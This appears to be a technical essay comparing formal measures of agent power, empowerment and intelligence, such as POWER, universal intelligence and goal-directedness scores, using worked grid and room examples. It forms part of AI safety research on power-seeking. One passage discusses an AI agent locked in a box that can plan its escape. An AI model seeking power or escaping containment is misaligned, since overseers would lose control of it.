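For large $n$, the last column grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The chance that a normal reward exceeds a high value $x$ shrinks about as fast as $e^{-x^2/2}$, and the best of $n$ rewards is typically near the value that only one in $n$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-x^2/2}$ equal to $1/n$ gives $x = \sqrt{2\ln n}$. The formula is somewhat too high. With a million exits it gives 5.3, while the true average is about 4.9.

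Since empowerment in this room is $\log_2 n$ bits, the formula equals about 1.18 times the square root of empowerment. To double the average best reward, an agent would need about four times as many bits, or $n^4$ exits instead of $n$. So returns diminish even when rewards have no upper limit, although much more slowly than with uniform rewards.

All of these columns put rooms in the same order, because more exits are always better. But the measures treat noise differently. In the room with two exits, if each action leads to the wrong exit 10% of the time, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. An agent that aims for the better place reaches it 90% of the time and ends up in the worse one 10% of the time. With uniform rewards, the better of two places is worth 2/3 on average and the worse one 1/3, so POWER is $0.9 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{3}$, or about 0.63. An agent with no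 choice would get 0.5. The noise therefore reduces empowerment by nearly half, but reduces the advantage of having a choice by only a fifth.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers an average defined without rewards. For every possible set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability with which the agent can land in that set, then averages these probabilities. In the room with $n$ exits, the agent can be certain of landing in any set that includes at least one of the $n$ places it can reach, so the average is $1 - 2^{-n}$, or more than 0.99 with eight exits. This is another form of average attainable utility, because each set amounts to a goal that assigns 1 to outcomes in the set and 0 to all others. Averaging over all sets is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each place to decide whether it counts as a success. These goals are so easy to satisfy that adding exits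 beyond the first few barely raises the average.

### Places to stay and places to pass through

In the room, the agent makes one choice and can't change it. Turner and colleagues also calculate POWER, again with uniform rewards, for three states that differ in what the agent can go on doing. The first is a dead end, where the agent has to stay forever, and its POWER is 1/2.

The second state is like a house with a garden, where the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. It can pick whichever has the higher reward and remain there, which gives a POWER of 2/3, the same as a room with two exits. The agent could also wander between the house and the garden, but that is never better than staying in the one with the higher reward. Such options, which Turner and colleagues call dominated, don't affect POWER. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories instead. An agent that can stay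 or move at every step has two possible trajectories after one step, four after two, and 1,024 after ten, so its empowerment over trajectories rises by one bit with each step while its POWER stays at 2/3.

In the third state, the agent can stay in the house indefinitely but has to leave the garden after one step. If the house is nicer, this makes no difference. If the garden is nicer, the best the agent can do is alternate. Let $h$ be the reward of the house and $g$ that of the garden. An agent that starts in the house and alternates gets $g, h, g, h$ and so on from the next step, which averages $(g + \gamma h)/(1+\gamma)$ once we apply the discount weights. An agent that stays gets $h$, which we can also write as $(h + \gamma h)/(1+\gamma)$. Either way, the result is the larger of $g$ and $h$, plus $\gamma h$, divided by $1+\gamma$. The larger reward is 2/3 on average and $h$ is 1/2, so

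$$\text{POWER} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

This is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares about little beyond the next step, and it falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as the agent gives more weight to the future. Restricting access to the garden therefore halves a far-sighted agent's advantage over an agent in the dead end.

The original version of empowerment doesn't reflect this loss. For any given number of steps, the agent can choose whether to end in the house or the garden, since it can wait in the house and go outside on the last step. Its empowerment is therefore 1 bit at every horizon, whether or not the garden is restricted.

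POWER also handles the two examples that Turner and colleagues used against empowerment. In the first, a traveller who can choose lunch and dinner separately should have more power than one whose choice of lunch determines dinner. Suppose that each traveller stays in the dinner town permanently and that $\gamma$ is 0.5, so that lunch counts for as much as everything after it. With uniform rewards, the traveller who can pick the better lunch and the better dinner has a POWER of 0.67, while the one who must choose between two fixed pairs has a POWER of 0.62. In the second example, the hall with two side rooms, empowerment alternated between 1 and 0 bits. An agent that starts in the hall visits the better side room at every odd step and returns to the hall at every even step. Its POWER follows the same formula as the house with the restricted garden, and settles at 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches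 1.

### An upper limit, and small steps

POWER is at most the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, because an agent can't do better than collect that reward at every step. Turner and colleagues show that a state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. With $N$ states and uniform rewards, the limit is $N/(N+1)$.

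The room with eight exits comes close to the limit. There are nine states, counting the room itself, so the limit is 9/10, but POWER is 8/9 because the agent has to leave the room. If the agent could also stay there indefinitely, POWER would reach the limit.

Another result concerns moves that an agent can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards are between $b$ and $c$, then

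$$\left|\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma)\,\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

This is because an agent in the worse of the two states can step to the better one and then do whatever it could have done by starting there. It loses at most one step's worth of reward, which hardly matters when $\gamma$ is near 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.95, or 0.01 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

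For example, with $\gamma$ at 0.95, POWER is 0.585 in the hall and 0.581 in a side room, a difference well inside the limit. One-step empowerment is 1 bit in the hall and 0 bits in a side room, because the only way out of a side room is back to the hall. For an agent that looks far ahead, large drops in POWER come from steps it can't easily undo. In the room with eight exits, going through any exit lowers POWER from 8/9 to 1/2 in one step, even though leaving may well serve the agent's goal.

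### Lottery tickets, soldiers and weak chess players

This measure assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function, so an ordinary person seems to have the power to pick a winning lottery ticket. In a talk published under the name TurnTrout, Turner gave a more extreme example. A person faces a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Because human brains are not secure systems, some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who sees it. If such a series exists, every optimal policy could begin with it, and the person's average attainable utility would still be high, even though nobody would call them powerful.

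The remedy from Turner and colleagues, to score an agent by the best policy it knows about, needs a function, $\text{pol}$, that returns such a policy for each reward function and discount factor. For discount factors below 1, the new measure is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the agent reaches after its first action, and the average covers the reward functions, the agent's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. If $\text{pol}$ always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

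The three visitors to the room with eight exits now get different scores. With uniform rewards, the one with a map scores 8/9, the one who has noticed only two exits scores 2/3, and the one who always takes exit 3 scores 1/2, the same as someone who has no choice. A visitor who misread the map and always ended up in the worst place would score 1/9, so under this version an agent can do worse than if it had no options.

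Turner and colleagues illustrate the effect of learning with their environment of two junctions. The left junction leads to two places that are easy to find. The right junction leads to three others, two of which are hard to find because each is reachable by only one of $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a number with ten billion zeros. The example ignores discounting, so only the place where the agent settles matters.

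At first the agent knows nothing about the environment and acts at random whatever its goal is, so its expected reward is 1/2 if rewards are uniform. After some exploration it knows how to reach every place except the two hidden ones, so it can choose the best of three and its expected reward rises to 3/4. Once it knows the whole environment, it can choose the best of all five, which raises its expected reward to 5/6.

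The ranking of the two junctions also reverses. In the second stage, the agent knows how to reach two places from the left junction, for a score of 2/3, and only one from the right, for a score of 1/2. Moving to either junction lowers the agent's score from 3/4. Once the agent knows about the hidden actions, the right junction scores 3/4 and the left still scores 2/3.

The revised measure also helps with a puzzle about games. Two bad chess players each have the power to win, in the sense that some line of play would beat the other's actual strategy. Turner told AXRP about work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If we measure each player's power by the best possible reply to what the others are doing, the powers add up to at least that total, and they equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing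 strategy alone. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, found it strange that everyone should be powerful as long as everyone plays badly. If we instead score each player by the strategy they would actually come up with, the surplus disappears, because the scores are then the payoffs from a real game.

After the TurnTrout talk, Rob Miles asked whether an agent that is locked in a box, but can think of a good plan for getting out, already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this is the main problem with using optimal value. Under ordinary POWER, an agent that can certainly get out in a step or two has almost the same score inside the box as outside it. Turner answered that an agent with consistent beliefs should not expect its power to rise, but it would see its power rise if something surprised it, for instance if escape had seemed too hard and then someone opened the box.

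Filan objected that many agents have no place to insert a goal. A program that has learned to play one Atari game takes in the screen and produces moves. It may have a goal in its neural network, but nobody can simply give it a different reward function and see what it does, which is what $\text{pol}$ requires. Turner agreed that this would be a serious concern for anyone trying to calculate the measure for a real system, but defended the idea as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power.

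Another questioner, Ben Pace, pointed out that a lot depended on the word "attainable", since nobody knows how to say which plans a human could find. Whether the person facing the soldiers counts as helpless depends on which plans are included. Turner suggested limiting how much experience the agent can learn from, or stopping its search for a plan after a certain time, but had no clean answer yet.

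## Performance averaged over environments

Even the version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge has to hand the agent a reward function, and Filan's Atari program has no place to put one. Universal intelligence avoids this difficulty, because it scores an agent by the reward that it actually collects in each environment. Nobody tells the agent what earns reward there, so it has to find out by acting. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ as

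$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

An environment $\mu$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history of actions, observations and rewards so far. The policy $\pi$ can also depend on this whole history, because an agent that ignored its past could not learn. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that $\pi$ collects in $\mu$.

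The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. This limit replaces discounting. A discount factor would fix how far ahead an agent needs to look, but some tasks would always require looking further ahead. For instance, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

$E$ is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, because a simple loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. (The lengths depend on the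 programming language, or "reference machine".)

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should favour simple explanations. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The simple answer can still be wrong sometimes. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "yes or no?" about each in turn, and hands over the note after every yes. By the thirteenth note, "yes" is clearly the sensible answer, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. An agent that chooses sensibly can still score well on an average over many environments, even if its choices occasionally end badly.

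Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure. It can only play chess, and chess has little weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. If an environment gives reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down", this learner can't learn to switch, because its table doesn't include its last action. A version with a longer memory can, so it scores higher.

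Other environments test planning. In one, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one round ahead will never climb.

### A goal inside every environment

Legg and Hutter use a reward signal to give an agent its goal. They also considered building the goal into the agent, which would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words, which would exclude agents without language. A reward signal avoids both problems. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but what it must do to collect it can be anything. Because the environment produces the reward, specifying an environment also specifies a goal.

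They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. A second game uses the same coins but pays a dollar for a wrong guess. Guessing no heads is then better than guessing one, because it is wrong three times in four. The coins behave identically in both games, but the games count as different environments because their payoffs differ.

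Any player who always makes the same guess averages 50 cents a round across the two games, because a guess that wins in one game loses in the other. A player who watches the payments can tell after one round which game it is, and then averages 50 cents in the first game and 75 in the second, or 62.5 cents overall. For every way that a world can work, the set $E$ contains a separate environment for each computable rule for paying rewards within the limit, so averaging over environments also averages over goals.

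Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs in a tiny programming language, treat each program as an environment, and average the reward that an agent collects over a fixed number of rounds. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight. Some programs would run forever, so Legg and Veness discard any that need more than 1,000 steps of computation in a round, which leaves about 90% of the programs.

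The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed. Legg and Veness run every program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. Any agent that ignores its rewards must also average zero, however skilled it is, because it behaves the same way in both versions and the rewards cancel out.

A more recent approach to measuring breadth starts from human psychology instead of the set of all computable environments. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, based on research into human abilities, and propose a protocol for evaluating AI systems.

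### The value of being told the goal

POWER varies only the reward function, which the agent knows before it acts, and keeps the transitions between states fixed. Universal intelligence evaluates one fixed agent across environments that differ in both transitions and rewards, so a single policy is scored on all the goals.

A single policy can never come out ahead. For any distribution of reward functions,

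$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^{\pi}_R\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R\right]$$

The left-hand side is the highest average performance that a single policy can achieve across the reward functions. The right-hand side is the average performance when the best policy is used for each reward function. The inequality holds because no policy can do better under a reward function than the best policy for that function, so no single policy's average can exceed the right-hand side.

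The difference between the two sides is how much an agent would gain, on average, from being told its goal before choosing a policy. In the earlier example with two exits and three reward functions, the two sides were 0.47 and 0.63. The difference is zero only if one policy is best for practically every goal.

The same argument applies to universal intelligence, where a specialist for each environment would know how that environment works and what it rewards. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Even with the unlimited computation it requires, AIXI can't beat a team of specialists that know in advance which environment they face.

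In the room with $n$ exits and uniform rewards, an agent that knows the rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. An agent that doesn't know them, and chooses only once, averages 1/2, because every exit looks the same. The value of being told is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n-1}{2(n+1)}$$

The average advantage of an informed agent over an uninformed one is zero with one exit, 0.17 with two and 0.39 with eight. Extra exits raise POWER in this room only because the agent knows its goal. An uninformed agent with 1,024 exits does no better, on average, than one with a single exit.

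Intelligence doesn't help here, because the agent learns about the rewards only when it is too late to use the information. Vanessa Kosoy discusses almost the same situation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In one environment, action A leads permanently to a worse state than action B does, and in another the reverse is true. No agent can learn to do well in both. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps "traps". Because of them, even AIXI isn't guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment.

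### Ten rounds in the room

Learning becomes useful if the agent gets to choose again. Suppose that the room has three exits, that the rewards stay the same throughout, and that the agent returns to the room after collecting each reward. It plays ten rounds, and only the rewards of the places count. A simple strategy is to try each exit once and then keep using the best one. The first three rounds yield 1/2 each on average, and the other seven yield the average of the best of three rewards, which is 3/4:

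$$\frac{3 \times \frac{1}{2} + 7 \times \frac{3}{4}}{10} = 0.675$$

An agent that knew the rewards in advance would average 0.75, and one that never learned them would average 0.5, so this strategy gains 70% of the benefit of knowing them in advance.

A slightly better strategy stops exploring when it finds a good enough exit. If the first reward is above 0.75, the agent stays with that exit. Otherwise it tries a second, and goes on to the third only if the better of the first two rewards is below about 0.74. This raises the average to 0.696, the most any uninformed agent can average over ten rounds. An agent that knew the rewards in advance would average 0.054 more per round.

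The gap shrinks with more rounds because trying every exit once lowers the total reward by a fixed amount, 0.75 for three exits. Over 100 rounds, the simple strategy therefore averages about 0.743. Exploring takes longer when there are more exits. An agent that tries all eight exits in ten rounds has only two rounds left to use what it has learned, and averages 0.58, compared with 0.89 for an agent that knows the rewards. POWER can therefore greatly overstate the value of extra options in a short test if the agent has to discover its goal.

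An agent can take a long time to learn how to get a reward, even in an environment that is easy to describe and has no traps. Kosoy describes a game in which an agent gets a reward only after entering the right password, and can try as often as it likes. A password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average to find it, whereas an agent that knew the password could enter it at once.

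Legg and Hutter acknowledge that tests based on reward mix up two abilities, working out what the task is and carrying it out. Suppose a visitor to the room with three exits knows all the rewards from the start but carelessly picks an exit at random in three rounds out of ten. That visitor averages $0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.675$, the same as the visitor who knew nothing and tried each exit once. The average doesn't show which of them had to learn the goal and which pursued a known goal badly.

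### Agents with goals of their own

An agent that always takes exit 1 averages 1/2 over uniform rewards, however many rounds it plays, and so does an agent that picks exits at random. But if the first agent's goal is to be in place 1, no other policy could serve it better. Measures of goal-directedness, such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues, are meant to detect this kind of consistency. Averaging over goals hides it, because the rounds in which place 1 is valuable cancel out those in which it isn't.

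The essay *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects that universal intelligence tests an agent on a wide range of goals but gives it credit for pursuing them only if it wants reward. If an AI system excels at making paperclips and ignores the reward signal, judging it by this measure is like calling it stupid because it makes few staples. Kosoy adds that many goals concern things an agent never observes, while the reward in Legg and Hutter's framework is always something the agent perceives. For example, someone may want fewer people to have malaria, including people they will never hear about.

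The essay suggests measuring how well an agent achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining energy, which helps with making either paperclips or staples. Capable agents that ignore reward would get credit under this measure, but their scores would still depend on their goals. An agent that wanted to die as quickly as possible would score poorly however skilled it was, and so might one that was too impatient to gather resources.

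A reader of the essay proposed another measure, the range of states that an agent could successfully steer towards. The essay's author asked in reply whether a paperclip maximizer can steer towards a world with few paperclips. It could if one part of it held the goal and the rest would work equally well for any other goal, but many agents, like Filan's Atari program, may not divide this way.

Averages over goals also can't show which goal an agent has. A visitor who always takes exit 1 and another who always takes exit 2 may want different things, but both average 1/2. Swapping the labels on the two exits would not change the distribution of rewards, so no score based on that distribution can distinguish the visitors. Empowerment can't distinguish them either, because they are in the same room, and effective empowerment is zero for both. To find out what an agent wants, an observer has to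 compare its behaviour with particular goals.

### Counting the policies that would do as well

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, propose a score for this kind of comparison. It asks how rare it would be for a policy to serve a given utility function at least as well as the agent does. They define it for agents that are part of the physical universe they reason about, which makes the full version complicated, but the main idea also works in simpler settings. Choose a utility function $U$, a set of beliefs about the environment, and a baseline distribution $\xi$ of policies. The score of an agent with policy $\pi$ is then

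$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\,\right]$$

where $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random from the baseline, and the expected utilities depend on the chosen beliefs. If half of the baseline policies would do at least as well, the agent scores 1 bit. If only one in a thousand would, it scores about 10 bits.

In the room with eight exits, suppose the baseline is eight equally likely policies, one for each exit. If the goal is to reach place 1, an agent that takes exit 1 scores 3 bits, because only one policy in eight does as well. An agent that takes exit 2 scores zero, because every policy does at least as well. If four of the eight places satisfy the goal, an agent that reaches one of them scores only 1 bit.

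The top score of 3 bits equals the room's empowerment, but an agent gets that score only by taking the one exit that serves the goal.

This score also differs from an average of rewards when success is easy. Legg and Hutter mention a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that acts at random gets the full reward there, but every agent gets zero on Kosoy and Appel's score because every other policy does just as well.

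The score depends on the baseline, and Kosoy and Appel suggest one that makes simple policies more likely. In the room with eight exits, if the baseline made every sequence of choices over ten rounds equally likely, only one sequence in $8^{10}$ would use exit 1 every time. An agent that did so would score 30 bits for the goal of always reaching place 1. With a baseline that favours simplicity, the agent would score much less, because "always take exit 1" is a very short instruction and would come up quite often.

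Averaging performance over environments still requires a utility function. Trying many and choosing the one that gives the agent its highest score is unreliable, because every policy is optimal for some contrived utility function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. Even an agent that chose its exits by rolling a die could seem to be carrying out a precise plan. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued along these lines that an observer can't work out an agent's utility function from its behaviour alone.

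Kosoy disagrees and proposes a further measure, ADAM, which looks for a utility function and a set of starting beliefs under which the agent's behaviour makes sense. It gives credit for how well the agent does under that interpretation and subtracts a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe the interpretation, so a goal explains behaviour well only if it is much simpler than the behaviour. Suppose the die produces ten exits with no pattern. A utility function that rewards exactly that sequence makes the agent look highly skilled, but the penalty for describing it cancels all or nearly all of the credit.

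An agent's ADAM score can't be much higher than the number of bits in the agent's shortest description. A program that played perfect chess by searching every line of play would take impossibly long to run, but its code would be short. It would therefore get a low score, even though few things pursue a goal more single-mindedly.

No one has shown that the best-fitting utility function is always close to the one an agent really has. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions must be equivalent, in a certain technical sense, if the same policy is AIXI's policy for both. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true.

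## Does more influence mean more attainable utility?

An observer who can't work out what an agent wants can still measure its influence. This would be a good substitute for knowing the agent's goal if agents with more influence could also do better at most goals. Salge and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", in which an agent that seeks empowerment without having any particular task will behave in ways that help with many tasks.

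As evidence, they pointed to programs that balanced a pole or found the middle of a maze just by seeking empowerment. They didn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and they named an obvious exception. An agent that seeks empowerment won't go to a state with little empowerment, even if that's where somebody wants it to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have fewer choices about where to go on holiday once they have a child. Nobody wants an AI assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. The hypothesis can't hold for every goal, so attempts to prove it deal with averages or worst cases.

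Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested the idea in a small grid. An agent that first learned to seek empowerment then needed less experience to learn to reach a particular square. But the choice of horizon mattered. Over 32 steps, the agent could get from almost any square to almost any other, so empowerment was nearly the same everywhere and gave the agent little to aim for. Schneider and colleagues dealt with this by adding up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on longer ones. POWER also levels out when moves are easy to undo and the agent looks far ahead.

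### Practising without a goal

An agent can also prepare for unknown tasks by learning a set of skills, which are labeled policies. It learns skills that lead to different states, so that an observer can tell which skill it is using from the states it visits. It does this by maximizing the mutual information between skills and states. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examines how well this prepares the agent for a reward function that it learns about only later.

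We can describe each policy by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later time discounted. Suppose that a room has three exits and we ignore the time spent in the room itself. "Always take exit 1" is then the point (1, 0, 0), and choosing an exit at random is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Together, all the policies form a triangle with one exit at each corner. Larger environments have more complicated shapes, but every reward function still has at least one best policy at a corner.

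The skills that maximize mutual information are also at corners, so each one is the best policy for some goal. But there are usually far too few of them to cover every goal. The number of distinct skills is normally no more than the number of states, while the number of corners can grow exponentially. With ten states and four actions, an agent would learn at most ten skills, but there could be more than a million corners. If it is later given a goal and picks the best of its ten skills, it will often do worse than the best policy for that goal.

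The average of the skills is more useful. In the main theorem, an agent starts with some distribution of time over states, then learns its reward function and changes to a new distribution. It is penalized for any reward it still misses and for how far the new distribution is from the starting one. The average of the skills that maximize mutual information is the starting distribution with the smallest worst-case penalty across possible reward functions, and that penalty equals the mutual information.

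For example, an agent in a room with two exits might start by using each exit half the time. If a huge reward is behind one of them, the agent has to switch to using only that exit, which is a change of 1 bit whichever exit it is. An agent that started by using the first exit 90% of the time would need a change of only 0.15 bits if the reward were behind the first exit, but 3.3 bits if it were behind the second.

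This result compares ways of starting in the same environment, so it doesn't show that an agent is better off where it has more influence. The worst-case cost actually rises with the number of exits, from zero with one exit to 3 bits with eight, because an agent with more options has more to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of learning is idealized, since the agent moves directly to a new distribution over states without having to discover which changes in its behaviour would produce it.

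### A person's influence and a person's reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* goes further and connects influence with the reward that someone actually gets. It imagines an assistant that increases a person's effective empowerment without knowing the person's goal. The theorem is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting, and $J$ is the average value that the person obtains over many reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how well the person chooses. They take each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so they act at random when $\beta$ is 0 and almost always take the best action when it is large.

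The theorem also assumes that the distribution of reward functions treats all states alike, that the person and the assistant can eventually reach every state, and that the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The direct effect of one action fades over a long period, but the action can still carry information about the distant future because both depend on the person's goal. Someone who buys running shoes today will probably be out running next month, mostly because they want to run. So an action can't reveal more about the distant future than it reveals about the goal. It reveals a lot about the goal only if different goals lead to clearly different choices, which requires some actions to be much better than others. The person will tend to take the better actions and receive their value.

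One step of the published proof doesn't hold in general. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and $\beta$ is 1. The person picks the good option 73% of the time, and the choice carries 0.11 nats of information about which option is good. The step would limit this information to $(0.73/e)^2$, or 0.07 nats. The example doesn't satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem may still be true, but it needs a better proof. For single choices, a weaker limit does hold: the information in nats is at most $\beta$ times the person's average advantage over choosing at random, which is 0.23 here.

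Even if the theorem is true, its guarantee is weakest for the people who choose best. With 1 nat of effective empowerment, the theorem's lower bound on $J$ is 0.54 when $\beta$ is 5, but only 0.05 when $\beta$ is 50.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained this way worked with a program that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random. In two other kitchens, the averages were 72 compared with 59, and 8.4 compared with 6.0. An assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward function did worse than the one trained this way in all three kitchens. No people took part, so these results don't show how well the method would serve a human cook.

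### Empowerment as a radius

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the influence a situation offers, regardless of which agent is in it. In this version of empowerment, an agent picks a skill and follows it until a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Empowerment is the most information the skill can give about the state at that time. Unlike the scripts in the original definition, skills can react to events.

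They give this quantity a geometrical meaning. Let $\mathcal{P}(s)$ be all the distributions over future states that an agent can produce from state $s$. In the room with three exits, this is the triangle again. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s'} p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also calculates for each action. It measures how different two distributions are, but it isn't an ordinary distance because swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value. We choose the central distribution $q$ that makes the farthest reachable future as near as possible. Empowerment is the divergence between that future and $q$, like the radius of the smallest circle around the triangle.

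With eight reliable exits, the centre gives each exit a probability of 1/8, and every exit is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits from the centre. With two exits and a 10% chance of going the wrong way, the agent can produce any distribution from 90/10 to 10/90. The centre is 50/50, and each end is 0.53 bits from it, which matches the earlier calculation.

Every skill the agent uses to reach this maximum must be equally far from the centre. This is why the two actions in the Blahut–Arimoto example had the same $d$ once their probabilities had settled.

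### The middle of the room, with the key

The radius helps explain why agents that seek empowerment often move to central places. On an open five-by-five grid, Ji and colleagues found that empowerment was highest in the middle square, from which the agent could move towards any side.

They then built a grid with a hallway and two side areas that an agent could enter only if it carried a key. The key was at the top of the hallway, and the agent started at the bottom. It could move in four directions, stay still, and pick up or put down the key. The agent walked past the middle of the grid, collected the key and returned to the middle, although it had not been given a reward for picking up keys. The middle square was always the physical centre, but the agent could get from there into the side areas only once it had the key.

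Doors can have a similar effect. Ji and colleagues divided an eight-by-eight grid with a wall and left a gap near a corner. An agent that looked about two steps ahead had the most empowerment in the middle of either half, where it had the most open space. An agent that looked about 20 steps ahead had the most at the gap, because the direction it chose there determined which half it would spend its time in.

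They also show that empowerment can be expressed as time saved. Suppose an agent in the room with eight exits wants to reach one particular place and returns to the room after each attempt. It needs eight attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it keeps to the right skill. The logarithm of this ratio is again 3 bits. In general, empowerment is the average logarithm of such ratios over the places where the agent ends up when it uses the best set of skills.

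### A minimum for average attainable utility

None of this yet involves rewards. To bring them in, Ji and colleagues draw the reward of each state $s'$ independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/b(s')$. The reference weights $b(s')$ add up to 1, and giving every state the same weight treats them all equally. (The variance depends on the weight so that splitting a state in two doesn't change the distribution of an agent's total reward.)

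The agent sees its reward function and picks its best skill. If $J(s)$ is its average reward when it does this, then

$$J(s) \;\ge\; \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{I}{2.02}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between skills and future states in nats, and $c$ is about 0.80. For the best possible set of skills, $I$ equals empowerment. An agent that could use any policy, including ones outside its set of skills, would do at least as well, so average attainable utility must be at least about half of empowerment. An agent with no choice would average zero under these reward functions, so the bound measures how much having a choice is worth.

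A room with four reliable exits shows how the proof works. We can count only the four places the exits lead to and give each a reference weight of almost 1/4, with a tiny weight for the room. The reward at each of the four places then has a variance of about 4.

1. Compare taking exit 1 with picking an exit at random. An agent that can use its best skill does at least as well as the better of these two options.
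2. Both options have an average reward of zero, so the better one is worth half the average size of the gap between them. The gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.73, so its average size is 1.38 and $J$ is at least 0.69.
3. Relate the gap to information. If each skill led to nearly the same future as the average of all skills, the gaps would be small, and the future would reveal little about which skill the agent chose. More exactly, $I$ is at most $c$ times the typical standard deviation of the gaps. In this room, $I$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, and the limit is also about 1.39.

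Combining these steps guarantees an average of at least 1.39/2.02, or about 0.69. The true average is about 2.06, three times as high. Almost all of the gap comes from the first step, which compares only two options although the agent can choose the best of four.

The bound becomes much looser as the number of exits grows. With equal weights on $n$ places, the standard deviation of each reward is $\sqrt{n}$, so the average best reward is $\sqrt{n}$ times the value for standard normal rewards.

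| Exits | Empowerment (nats) | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.37 | 7.06 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 3.44 | 104 |

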